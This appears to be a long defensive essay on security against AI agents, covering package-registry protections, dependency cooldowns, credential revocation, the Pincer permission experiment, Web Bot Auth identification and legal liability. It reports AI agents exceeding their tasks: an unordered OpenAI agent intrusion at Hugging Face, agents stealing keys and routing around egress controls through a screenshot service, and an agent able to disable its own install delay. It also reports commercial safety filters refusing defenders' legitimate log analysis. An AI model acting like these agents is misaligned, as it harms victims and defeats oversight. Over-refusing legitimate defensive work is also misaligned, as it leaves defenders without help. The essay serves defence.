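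Trusted publishing is spreading, but most PyPI uploads still did not use it at the end of 2025. Patch Day Alert's *What 14 days of TeamPCP told us about registry defense in 2026* cites PyPI's review of 2025, which found that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing, that they accounted for roughly 20% of uploads, and that 17% of uploads carried attestations. npm forced maintainers off its old long-lived tokens by revoking them on December 9, 2025, and its newer tokens last at most 90 days.

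Trusted publishing confirms where a release was built, but not whether an attacker controlled the build. Boris Cipot of the security company Black Duck told SC Media that in newer attacks, the attackers run code inside the build system, steal its short-lived tokens and publish as the trusted process. A malicious release can therefore carry a valid attestation. Short-lived tokens still help because the attacker has to be inside the build at the right moment and cannot save a token for later.

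npm's staged publishing, introduced in May 2026, adds a barrier outside the build. A release waits until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity, such as a code or a hardware key. An agent inside the build system would also have to get hold of the maintainer's second factor or trick the maintainer into approving the release. Staged publishing is optional, however, and a busy maintainer may approve releases without reading them.

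GitHub has made other protections the default. With npm version 12, packages no longer run installation scripts unless the user approves them. This removes the worms' quickest way to spread, though malicious code can still run when someone uses the package. If someone changes the email address on a high-impact npm account or signs in with a recovery code, npm makes the account read-only for 72 hours, which gives the real owner time to notice a takeover before the thief can publish anything.

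PyPI no longer accepts new files for releases more than 14 days old. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains that a thief with a project's token could have added a malicious file to an old release that users had trusted for years, though PyPI knew of no case where this had happened. Maintainers who want an old release to support a new version of Python now have to publish a new release instead. In the forum discussion *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, one maintainer explained that the rule also broke a nightly rehearsal of his publishing process on PyPI's test site.

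PyPI also now rejects disposable email addresses at registration. This adds an obstacle for an agent such as Mythos 5, but one with an ordinary free mailbox could still register.

### Scanning and quarantine

Some malicious packages will get through, so registries also need to find and withdraw them. People create roughly 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day, far more than its staff can read. PyPI relies on outside researchers who scan uploads and report malware through a priority channel. It can then quarantine a package, which stops people from installing it while staff investigate.

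PyPI's *Incident Report* on the LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks (2026) says that attackers obtained a publishing token after compromising another tool and added credential-stealing code to both packages. For LiteLLM, the first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. The malicious versions stayed available for a total of 2 hours and 32 minutes, and users downloaded them more than 119,000 times. For Telnyx, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine, but the whole process still took 3 hours and 42 minutes.

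Automation helps little if the first report comes late. PyPI has since acted faster, taking 42 minutes during an attack on PyTorch Lightning in April, according to Patch Day Alert. A popular package could still be installed thousands of times in that period. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were set to fetch the newest version. The others had fixed, or pinned, a version, so they did not receive the malicious one automatically. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records the exact version and a digital fingerprint of its contents.

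### Waiting before installing a new release

Users can give scanners more time by refusing to install very new releases, a practice called a dependency cooldown. The Mythos 5 package that Claude published was online for about an hour before PyPI removed it, so an installer with a one-day delay would have ignored it the whole time it was available. The package had no earlier version to fall back on, so the installation would have stopped with an error.

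A one-day delay before installing new packages would have protected every machine that used it. A malware scanner, like the one that installed this package, cannot use such a delay, so it needs to run on an isolated machine with no valuable credentials. The same is true of any platform that opens strangers' files.

The malicious LiteLLM and Telnyx packages were also removed within a day. Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* finds that waiting one day before installing new releases would have stopped the spread of malicious versions of Axios, a widely used JavaScript package. Some attacks last longer. William Woodruff, who argued for cooldowns in November 2025, examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week, though ten is a small sample. The delay works best against attackers who rely on speed, because an attacker who knows about it can write code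 that stays inactive until it has passed.

Several package managers have adopted the idea quickly. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, counts five for JavaScript that added a delay setting within six months, the last being npm in February 2026. The three main Python installers have one too, and the Ruby tool Bundler followed in June. The idea was still under discussion for Go and several other languages, and Nesbitt found no discussion of it for Maven and Gradle, which many Java projects use. The setting has at least fourteen names, so a company that works in several languages has to learn and maintain several versions of the same rule.

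A default protects more people than a setting they must find and switch on. In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day delay the default in Dependabot, its tool for proposing software updates. GitHub chose three days because that "pushes you past the window where most of these attacks live," as quoted in Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security*. The delay applies only to updates that Dependabot proposes, so a programmer, or an agent working for one, can still install a package published ten minutes ago.

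An agent that can edit its own settings could turn off the delay on new package releases. Operators should therefore enforce the delay somewhere the agent cannot change, such as on the server that supplies its packages. Gem.coop, a community-run server for Ruby packages, offers an experimental source that holds back new releases for 48 hours, whatever the settings on the user's machine.

#### If everyone waits

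The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who delay installing new releases depend on others to install the malware first and get hacked. If everyone waited, it seems nobody would notice the malware until the delay ended. In a forum thread about the essay, a commenter who claims to have written the original proposal replied that security companies find most of this malware by scanning and have a financial reason to find it quickly. The commenter cited LiteLLM as an example.

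The reply is mostly convincing. Endor Labs says it quarantined all six infected bioinformatics packages within 30 minutes, which fits the claim that scanners can act without waiting for victims. But in the LiteLLM case, PyPI also credits 13 reports from "concerned users" with speeding up its response, without saying how many of those users had installed the package. If everyone waited, registries would probably lose some useful warnings about malware that scanners miss.

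Users would be no worse off against an attack of that kind even if everyone waited. If scanners found nothing during a three-day wait, the attack would begin on the fourth day instead of the first, with roughly the same number of victims. In practice, people choose different delays, from two hours for automatic updates in the code editor VS Code to 21 days for Snyk's automatic upgrades, so those who install early would still give the rest some warning.

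The same essay proposes separating publication from distribution, so that every new release spends time in public view before anyone's computer installs it automatically. The Linux distribution Debian already does something similar, with new uploads going to an "unstable" version first and usually reaching the "testing" version after two to ten days. *On dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025), also critical of waiting, proposes fixing the causes instead, by installing packages inside sandboxes and keeping a public log of signed releases. Both proposals are compatible with waiting, and npm's decision to turn off installation scripts already goes some way towards insanitybit's proposal.

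#### Urgent repairs

Delaying the installation of new releases holds back good releases as well as malicious ones. The delay matters most when a release fixes a flaw that attackers already know about, since agents can now turn a published fix into a working attack. Dependabot therefore proposes security updates immediately. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the delay for a package when the installed version has a known vulnerability. In pip, Python's standard installer, users can override the delay for a single installation.

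These exceptions work only when someone has identified the update as a security repair. If developers fix a vulnerability without recognising it as one, the delay still applies. A delay of one to three days seems a reasonable compromise for most users, since it would have covered the short attacks described here and adds little to the time many organisations already take to update. An organisation that chooses 21 days needs a reliable way to spot urgent repairs.

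### Exposed credentials

Registries can shorten the life of a publishing token, but people leave many other kinds of key in public code, datasets and logs. The company that issued a leaked key is in the best position to deal with it, because it knows what its own keys look like, can check whether one still works, and can revoke it without waiting for the owner. If Hugging Face had scanned its public datasets for its own keys and revoked them automatically, the 14 that an agent found there in July would have been useless.

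GitHub lets anyone who finds certain GitHub tokens submit them for revocation, wherever they were exposed. In March 2026 it extended this service to cover tokens used by applications as well as personal ones. Since June, companies have also been able to revoke all of one user's credentials at once. This helps when a worm has searched a programmer's computer, because the victim may not know which credentials it took.

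Automatic revocation can interrupt legitimate work. If a small company has left its key in public code, its website may stop working in the middle of the night, when nobody is available to replace the key. The interruption usually does less harm than an intrusion, and the issuer can reduce that harm by telling the owner immediately and making the key easy to replace.

Scanning also has to find a key before an agent does, and it cannot reach private places such as the store where July's agents shared their keys. Keys that expire within minutes or hours stop working whether or not anyone finds them. They suit automated systems best, because software can request a new key for each job, which would be tedious for a person.

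### Outbound access on machines that run agents

Even when an operator blocks all outside addresses by default, every exception deserves suspicion, because a permitted service may pass requests on to others, as OpenAI's package store did. Agents also used a public screenshot service to load a page and read data from the resulting picture. An agent with access to such a service may in effect be able to reach the whole internet.

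A company whose agent deals with customers' websites cannot cut the agent off from the internet completely, the way OpenAI at first did with its research sandboxes. The company must keep adding to the agent's list of approved addresses and may eventually approve a broad range just to stop the errors.

Small software projects may get help from the services they already use. GitHub Actions, which builds and tests code for many projects, has a network firewall in technical preview. It currently records outbound connections without blocking them, so it could reveal a stolen credential leaving the machine but would not prevent the theft. GitHub plans to add blocking.

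### Permission for each task: the Pincer experiment

Besides limiting where an agent can send data, defenders should apply least privilege to the files it can open. The leaders consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among AI security priorities. Systems usually ask the user whenever an agent needs more access, but users tire of these requests, approve them without much thought, and rarely withdraw permissions when a task ends. A reviewing model like the one in Codex can spare users these requests, but it may miss a dangerous command inside a script with a harmless-sounding name.

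*Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) controls which files an agent may read or change, instead of judging the wording of its commands. The agent starts with no access to file contents and must request each file it needs. A separate model, the "digital twin", decides each request based on the user's habits, which it has learned from past instructions and approvals. If the twin approves, the operating system opens that file to the agent for the rest of the task. The operating system checks every attempt to access a file, so the agent cannot get round a refusal by using another program.

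To reduce the risk that the same tricks will deceive both the agent and the twin, the twin approves a request only if three votes are all in favour. For one vote, Pincer shows the twin only the user's own instructions and approvals, together with the request, in which meaningless codes replace the file names. The twin can still recognise a file it has seen before, but a misleading name cannot affect its vote. Another vote takes the file's contents into account, and the third uses a policy that the twin wrote for the task in advance.

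Rathee and colleagues tested Pincer on synthetic records of a software developer and a lawyer, with 138 attack cases and 161 legitimate requests. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent. The table gives the results for cases in which the agent asked for the relevant file.

| Defence | Forbidden files obtained: developer / lawyer | Legitimate files obtained: developer / lawyer |
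|---|---|---|
| No permission check | 93.2% / 41.0% | 72.8% / 95.6% |
| Judge with fixed safety rules | 48.9% / 30.9% | 98.1% / 93.7% |
| Judge that learns from the user but lacks Pincer's isolation | 61.9% / 32.6% | 98.1% / 96.2% |
| Policy written before the task starts | 63.5% / 16.0% | 91.3% / 98.1% |
| Pincer | 28.4% / 8.1% | 89.7% / 90.9% |

Pincer gave away far fewer forbidden files than the alternatives, but it also refused about one legitimate request in ten. Without isolation, judges that learned from the user did worse than fixed rules in both settings, apparently because the attacker could influence what they learned.

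Here too, repeated requests raise an agent's chance of success. If an agent asked for five different forbidden files and each decision were independent, it would obtain at least one 81% of the time in the developer's case and 34% in the lawyer's. Pincer therefore needs a limit on refused requests, or an alarm that stops the task after a few of them. Rathee and colleagues prove that Pincer never grants a file unless the vote protected from outside text also approves, but that vote can still be wrong.

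The evidence has other gaps. AI models wrote the test data, and the experiment covered only files. Each setting also used a different AI model, so nobody can tell whether the lawyer's better results came from the work or from the model. Token use is a more immediate obstacle. The simpler judges used roughly two to five times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and Pincer added two to three times on top. Rathee and colleagues expect to reduce this by handling requests in batches. For now, a small operator would get more from giving each agent its own folder and limited account, which ordinary operating systems already allow.

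### Who pays

Large companies can treat most of these measures as engineering costs, but volunteer maintainers have to find time for the changes and for every extra approval, often without being paid for software that others depend on. Trusted publishing on PyPI works with four build services, so a maintainer who publishes from a home computer has to move to one of them or keep using tokens. npm disrupted many maintainers' routines when it withdrew its old tokens, as Gooding (2026) describes in *npm to Implement Staged Publishing After Turbulent Shift Off Classic Tokens*. Maintainers had supported GitHub's plan but warned about its effects on automated builds and token management, according to Gooding's earlier article, *Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub’s New npm Security Plan* (2025).

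The registries may have very little money. The nonprofit Python Software Foundation runs PyPI, and Alpha-Omega funds the foundation's two security specialists. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook says only one of them works on PyPI full-time, and it predicted that none of PyPI's main structural changes would arrive before 2027. PyPI stopped accepting new files for old releases in July 2026, sooner than predicted, but its own version of staged publishing still depends on an unfinished technical standard. Companies that install Python packages millions of times a week could pay for more staff at a cost few of them would notice.

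Small website owners have fewer options. The owner of the German wiki that agents filled with messages could require approval for every edit, but then someone would have to read the edits, and genuine visitors may stop contributing. Small sites benefit most from protections that their hosting company or software supplier turns on by default. A default can also cause problems for everyone at once, as npm's maintainers found, so the supplier needs to give notice and let users opt out.

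## How can operators recognise an agent and respond in time?

Some agents identify themselves to operators because their companies cooperate. Operators must recognise the rest by their behaviour. This works for many attackers' agents, because most of them still work fast and leave obvious traces. An alarm is useful only if a person or an automatic rule acts on it in time. In July, Hugging Face did not shut out the last of OpenAI's agents until the third day of the intrusion.

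### Agents that identify themselves

Websites have long used robots.txt, a text file that lists which pages automated visitors should not access. A site can set different rules for named visitors, for example to allow a search engine but exclude a company that collects training data. These rules are only requests, so a program can ignore them. A program can also give a false name, because the field it uses to identify itself accepts any text. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* describes such impersonation as a persistent problem.

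Sites can also check a request's network address, but many agents run on rented cloud machines, whose addresses belong to the cloud company. The volunteers who traced OpenAI's agents across public wikis had this problem with Microsoft addresses.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a stronger method called Web Bot Auth. The sender signs each request with a private key, and the website checks the signature with a matching public key (Rijo, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, 2026). Anyone can read the public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce a matching signature. The current draft is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Meunier of Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major of Google.

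If the company running the city planner's agent adopted the scheme, the agent's request to the weather database would go as follows.

1. Beforehand, the company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed place on its own website.
2. The agent asks the database for a page and adds three lines to the request. One line gives the directory's address. Another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, its start and expiry times, and a fingerprint of the key. The remaining line is the signature itself.
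3. The database's server fetches the directory, or uses a recent copy, and picks the key with the matching fingerprint.
4. The server checks the signature with that key. The check fails if someone has altered a covered part of the request or signed it with a different key.
5. If the check succeeds, the server applies whatever rule its owner has set for that company, such as a limit of 100 requests a minute.

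A valid signature ties the request to whoever controls the directory. Meunier and Major stress that it does not show whether that party is honest or whether the site should grant the request. In their sample request, the signature lasts just over three hours and covers only the names of the website and the directory, so anyone who copied it could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expired. The company can prevent most such reuse by also signing the page's address and the type of request.

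The draft has no way to cancel a stolen signing key immediately. The owner can remove the key from the directory, but websites that hold a copy of the directory will accept the key until that copy expires. In the draft's sample directory, copies last 24 hours.

Progress has been slower than planned. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the working group started in October 2025 and was due to submit its main specifications for approval by the end of April 2026. The IETF's history of the draft shows that the group adopted it only on September 1. Several traffic-filtering services already support the method. Google signs some requests from some of its agents but advises websites to keep relying on the older checks for now.

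Signing requests could still have shortened some of the incidents of 2026. An outside researcher had to work out that thousands of odd requests to the UN's statistics service probably came from OpenAI, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. A developer can add signatures at the gateway its agents' traffic leaves through, where the agents cannot remove them. Requests from an agent that exceeded its task would then still identify its developer, unless the agent found a route around the gateway, as July's agents did.

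### Tying an agent to a responsible party

A signature leads to a web address, but that address may not identify anyone a victim could hold to account. Meunier and Major accept that an agent's owner can abandon one address and set up another. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) describes a further step, identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a legally recognised person or company. For example, each phone call an agent makes could carry a tag identifying the person who controls the agent. That person may share responsibility with a manager who reviews the agent's work or the company that employs its user.

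The identity also does not have to be public. Chan and colleagues suggest that only authorised parties might see it, for instance in a legal case, or that a website's operator might learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes using a canary to trace agents that carry no identifier. A canary is distinctive material that an intruding agent reads as it works. If the agent uses a model hosted by its developer, the canary passes through the developer's systems, and the developer can search for it to find the account behind the agent. This does not work when an attacker runs an open-weight model on private hardware. If the attacker has stolen access to a hosted model, the search identifies the account's owner rather than the attacker.

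Inside a company, an agent often works under an employee's account, so nobody can tell the employee's actions from the agent's. In October, NIST published ten principles for avoiding this in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026; summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*). Each agent should have its own identity, which investigators can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal and temporary, people should take part in high-stakes decisions, and the system should keep a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter.

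The principles grew out of a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which drew more than 600 responses. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide, so in late 2026 companies have a list of goals but no tested NIST design to copy. In an August post, NIST said that many of the problems had existed in identity management for decades, and that companies under pressure to show a return on AI may fall back on outdated practices.

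### Should websites require identification?

Meunier and Major let each company choose whether to sign its agents' requests, and each website choose how to treat unsigned ones. They also warn against drawing conclusions from a missing signature, since most requests are unsigned. But if large websites began to refuse unsigned agents, signing would become compulsory in practice.

Supporters of more identification point out that many people may use the same agent service. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the problem this creates, and Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* repeats its example of Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. A bank notices that one client is guessing passwords, but it deals only with Ezra, so banning her also shuts out the other three.

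Cloudflare has proposed Trusted Agent Delegation, which combines several levels of user identification with a record of each party's reputation. A site could presumably require less identification from an agent that reads a page than from one that opens an account. Cloudflare's partner, Tools for Humanity, develops technology for proving that a user is a real person, so both companies could profit if sites asked for more identification. They are right, though, that blocking all agents would turn away customers. In a poll of 2,026 American adults by the fraud-prevention company SEON, 68% said they used an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week.

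Techdirt's *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF* objects that new standards could restrict lawful crawling and help companies charge for access. It mainly criticises an IETF group, separate from Web Bot Auth, that wants robots.txt to express preferences about AI use. Those preferences could become legally binding in some countries. The article approves of Web Bot Auth's aim of protecting sites from aggressive bots.

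Stricter rules could hurt independent researchers. A volunteer used an agent to trace OpenAI's wiki posts, and sites that admitted only agents from an approved list might have refused it. Whoever keeps such a list would have considerable power over which agents get access. Cloudflare's directory of known bots already has more than 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week. Under its charter, the IETF's Web Bot Auth group is supposed to avoid such bottlenecks and address effects on the openness of the web.

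A key tied to one person would also let websites track that person, so Meunier and Major recommend keys that represent a company or a role. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that lets a site admit the bots it wants, and limit how much they request, without linking a request to a particular sender, but a site could not use it to find out who had caused harm.

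*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that, in China, an agent's owner should stay anonymous unless a legal process requires disclosure, for example after fraud. How well this would protect people would depend on who controls the process and how easily officials can start it.

These aims conflict less if a site treats reading and acting differently. To protect a public page from overload, a site only has to limit how much each visitor requests, which it can do without learning who they are. Requiring visitors to identify themselves before reading public pages would burden researchers and ordinary users but stop few attackers, who can use someone else's identity. A site has a much better reason to require a traceable owner before an agent publishes a package or moves money.

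### When an agent looks like a customer

None of these schemes can recognise an agent that uses a stolen credential. When OpenAI's agents used other people's Hugging Face keys, the requests looked as if they came from the keys' owners. Anyone using a stolen signing key would likewise be mistaken for its owner, and would also benefit from the owner's reputation.

Network addresses can mislead in the same way. In the six-hour credential theft that Mandiant investigated, the attacker's agents worked from the victim's cloud and switched addresses automatically, according to Help Net Security. Other attackers exploit the fact that companies now expect to see AI tools at work. After breaking into cryptocurrency companies, a suspected North Korean group created GitHub tokens named after Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to blend in.

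Identification therefore mainly separates cooperative agents from unknown ones. To find an intruder among its known customers, an operator has to examine the activity on their accounts.

### What behaviour gives away

An agent that steals a key gains the key owner's permissions but usually uses them differently. Sally Vincent of the security company Exabeam said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* that unfamiliar tools, unusual data access and changes in volume can expose an attacker who has valid credentials. Exabeam sells this kind of monitoring, but the reasoning is sound, especially for machine accounts, whose work varies less than a person's. A server that prepares dataset previews, for example, does the same few things all the time. One of Hugging Face's preview servers began collecting credentials, which no preview requires.

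A refusal followed by a new approach, such as another account or a different service, is a better sign of a determined agent than the number of requests. An operator may have to combine records from several systems to see this pattern. Counting requests is not enough, since the UN's statistics service received fewer than 250 suspicious requests a day on average. At Hugging Face, the agents worked from many short-lived sandboxes, so a rule that counted requests from each source separately could easily have missed them.

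False alarms limit how sensitive detection rules can be. Suppose a platform handles a million sessions a day, ten of which belong to hostile agents. Its rules catch nine of the ten but also flag one in every thousand ordinary sessions. Staff would receive about 1,009 alarms a day, and fewer than 1% would be real.

Decoys produce few false alarms. A decoy system looks useful but has no legitimate users, and a decoy credential looks like a working key but opens nothing. Hardly anyone has a good reason to touch either, so almost any use of one deserves attention. Symantec used a decoy AI service to capture the instructions of an attacker's agent.

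Decoy credentials work particularly well against agents because an agent can test every key it finds within moments. If one of the 14 keys that an OpenAI agent found on July 10 had been a decoy, it could have raised an alarm the day before the intrusion.

A decoy key left in public will cause some false alarms, because security researchers and automatic scanners also test keys they find. A decoy inside a private network will cause fewer, but it can raise an alarm only after an intruder has got in. An agent that has the access it needs may never touch a decoy, and whoever runs it can tell it to avoid keys that seem too convenient. Still, a decoy key costs almost nothing, so even a small organisation can plant several.

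### Why attackers' agents may become quieter

Attack frameworks such as ARTEX still "trade stealth for velocity," according to Google's November report, quoted by Help Net Security. Google's security team has deployed rules to detect ARTEX's behaviour and volume of activity.

Rules written for one tool may stop working once someone modifies it. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports that a modified version of another framework, PentAGI, scanned numerous organisations in Asia between late August and early October.

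Working slowly also hinders an attacker who uses agents less than it hinders a human intruder. If an agent sends a target only one request a minute, the target may notice nothing unusual. But an attacker who runs 1,000 such agents against 1,000 targets still makes 1,000 attempts a minute.

People who run online influence campaigns already make their models look human. Help Net Security describes a platform that used prompts to get "intentional typos". A contractor was building another platform, where new accounts would imitate ordinary scrolling and browsing before posting campaign messages. Hiding inside a company's network is a different task, but an attacker could similarly have an agent copy an employee's working hours and pace.

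Google expects attackers' agents to become stealthier, and sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to appear within three to six months (February to May 2027). Google sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in the warning. The direction of the forecast is still believable, because exploit_agent had already gone further than anything in Google's September report, but the dates are little more than an informed guess.

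### How Hugging Face studied its intrusion

Hugging Face used AI to detect and reconstruct the intrusion. The company's monitoring produces more warnings than staff can easily check, so a language model helps sort them. In July, a combination of warnings revealed the intrusion.

The security team then ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. These agents built a timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days and allowed it to "match the adversary's speed".

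That claim is fair for the analysis but not for the whole response. On Saturday, July 11, agents obtained the first live credentials about eleven and a half hours before they ran a command on a server, so a responder who received a clear alarm would have had time to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week, which suggests part of that weekend's delay came before a person was involved.

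Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026) that his team had probably caught the attack before "the initiating humans" became involved. OpenAI's announcement the next day showed that nobody had ordered the attack. Delangue was guessing about motive, and a team that relied on his guess might have wrongly expected a human attacker to take over.

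### When safety filters refuse defenders

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which it did not name. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month earlier. They ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face now advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

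Developers had reasons to set strict filters that summer. In June, the US government used export controls to stop Anthropic from distributing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that people could get round Fable's cyber filters. The Stack reports that when Anthropic released the models again on June 30, it said it had deliberately set its filters to block some requests that were probably harmless. It is not known whether Anthropic's filters were among those that blocked Hugging Face.

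David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that American companies should not limit their models on tasks that Chinese models perform easily. Delangue said that defenders need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code during an incident. He benefits from this argument because his business depends on open models, but the incident supports it.

An investigator and an attacker may submit the same code. Loosening a filter for anyone who claims to be investigating an attack would therefore also help groups like GTG-1002, which lied to Claude about its purpose.

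Sacks's argument is strongest for tasks that open models already do well. GLM-5.2 could analyse the logs, so blocking that work on commercial models protected nobody. An attacker who wants to find new flaws in well-defended software may still need the best closed models, and refusals can delay that attacker until open models catch up. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

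Developers are trying to resolve this by checking who is asking as well as what they ask for. OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Project Glasswing give approved defenders access to cyber capabilities that the companies withhold from the public. In September, OpenAI's own agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, which suggests that outside defenders with similar access might find comparable flaws.

Requiring approval in advance can exclude companies that have never had a serious intrusion, because they may not have applied before one begins. Volunteer maintainers and small website owners may also find it hard to prove that they are defenders, even though other people's software may depend on their work. If attackers take over an approved account, they gain the same abilities as its owner.

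Approved defenders may also have to send confidential evidence to the developer. In July, Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents had attacked it. If it had sent its logs to OpenAI, it would have given evidence, including its stolen credentials, to the company responsible for the attack.

A model on the victim's own machines avoids that problem but requires suitable hardware. One reader commenting on Hugging Face's post asked whether smaller organisations could afford this kind of analysis. Another claimed that four small AI computers could run GLM-5.2, but offered no test results. It makes sense for a large platform to arrange both approved access and a local model. A small platform may need someone else to run the analysis.

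### The race between repair and attack

Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* explains that a published patch gives attackers a clue to the flaw it fixes. Systems such as exploit_agent can already turn that clue into an attack without human involvement.

Defenders may have little time to respond once a software flaw becomes known. Four days after two flaws in PaperCut's server software became known, a campaign that probably used a language model was targeting hundreds of organisations. IT-Administrator attributes this observation to Greynoise, a company that monitors internet traffic. Google presented the case as an example, so it does not show how long the delay usually is.

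Suppose a repair is available on the day a flaw becomes known, and an attack follows four days later. An organisation that installs repairs on one fixed day each month has about a 13% chance of being ready, and one that installs them on a fixed day each week has about a 57% chance. An organisation that installs repairs daily would be ready if the repair worked and reached every machine.

According to Google's figures, published vulnerabilities and exploits both nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Zero-day exploits rose less steadily, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. If the 2026 average covers January to August, most of that rise came from August's peak of 22, because the previous seven months averaged between nine and ten.

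John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said attackers mostly exploit known flaws that organisations have not fixed. He argued that defenders will need their own agents to keep up. An agent could find every machine running the flawed software, test the fix and help install it. It could also check AI-written exploits, many of which do not work but now take up defenders' time.

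Installing every security update immediately is risky, because a faulty update can stop a service just as an attack can. A hospital, for example, cannot restart critical machines whenever an update appears. It can block outside access to the vulnerable feature while it tests the update, or isolate the machine from the network if patients do not depend on the connection.

Software makers can help by releasing a fix as soon as they publish the corrected code. Brotli's fix was public but unreleased for seven months, during which anyone who compared the old and new code might have found the flaw before OpenAI's agents did.

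### Which responses can be automatic

A person who has to approve every response may not keep up with an agent. Automating a response makes most sense when it affects few people, staff can reverse it quickly, and a false alarm would do less harm than a delay. The table applies these criteria to common responses.

| Response | Likely effect of a false alarm | Suitable for automation? |
|---|---|---|
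| Cancel a credential that one job uses | The job stops and needs a new credential | Yes |
| Isolate one of many identical workers | Other workers take over its jobs | Yes |
| Slow down an unknown sender | A legitimate visitor waits longer | Yes |
| Quarantine a new package release | Users cannot install that release for a while | Usually, with quick human review |
| Cancel a credential that many services share | All those services may stop | Only with a tested replacement ready |
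| Isolate the main database or sign-in server | Most users may lose access | A person should normally decide |
| Block a whole agent service | All its customers lose access | A person should normally decide |

The responses an operator can automate depend largely on how it has arranged its systems. If every job has its own credential, software can revoke one credential without disturbing the other jobs. An operator that uses one key everywhere must either leave an intruder inside or shut down its own services.

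Tang and Saadé recommend adjusting an agent's authorisation according to its behaviour and the surrounding risk. For example, a platform could restrict an agent to read-only access after refusing several of its requests, then ask its operator to confirm the task. This would delay an honest operator by a few minutes but prevent a determined agent from changing anything through that account.

Attackers can also set off automatic responses on purpose. If ten failed sign-ins lock an account, anyone who knows the username can lock out the owner. An agent could do this to thousands of accounts. Operators should limit how many accounts or machines a rule can disable before it has to alert a person.

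Meunier and Major guard against a similar failure in Web Bot Auth. Websites should stop accepting a key if the company's directory no longer lists it. But if the directory is unreachable, they must keep their existing copy of it, because otherwise a brief outage could invalidate the company's keys across the web. Other automatic rules also need to distinguish evidence of misuse from a system that has merely stopped responding.

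Isolation also preserves evidence that deletion would destroy. An operator can cut a suspicious worker's network connection, save its memory and disk, and cancel every credential the worker could reach. If the operator cancelled only the credential that triggered the alarm, the agent could keep using the others.

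## Does the law constrain agents, or only the people behind them?

The law constrains agents only through the people and organisations behind them, since an agent cannot pay a fine or be imprisoned. *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, points out that an agent is not a legal person, so civil liability has to fall on someone connected with it. The law works fairly well when a person used the agent to attack. Criminal law is harder to apply when an agent breaks in without anyone intending it to, because the main American and British offences depend on what a person intended or knew. Victims can still sue for negligence, though they may find it hard to recover purely financial losses. California's law on reporting AI incidents probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion, because nobody was injured.

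### Whom the law can reach

When an agent exceeds its task, there is usually someone to take legal action against, but that person may not have knowingly done anything wrong. The man whose assistant removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list had only asked it for a place in a class. A company whose agent breaks into another company's systems is in a similar position, but it had more ways to prevent the intrusion and can more easily pay for the damage.

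A person who directs an agent to attack has the required intent, and using an agent is no more of a defence than using any other program. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Finding and arresting them is harder. Anthropic believes that the Chinese state sponsored GTG-1002, so its members are unlikely ever to appear in an American court. Other attackers hide behind stolen accounts. If an attacker hijacks someone else's agent, the owner has not committed the attacker's crime, although people harmed by the agent might sue the owner for securing it poorly.

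When nobody controls an agent, the law can only apply to whoever released, abandoned or lost it. If nobody can identify that person, a court can still authorise action against a machine. In 2021 a US court let the FBI remove malicious code from hundreds of private email servers whose owners had failed to remove it. A similar order might let officials disable a running agent without knowing who started it, but only on machines within the court's jurisdiction.

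### What a prosecutor has to prove

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes unauthorised access a crime and lets some victims sue. Britain's equivalent is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Legislators wrote both with human intruders in mind. The table lists the offences that most closely match an intrusion by an agent.

| Offence | What the accused must have intended or known | Difficulty if nobody ordered the intrusion |
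|---|---|---|
| CFAA: obtaining information through unauthorised access | Intended the access | No person meant to enter the victim's computer |
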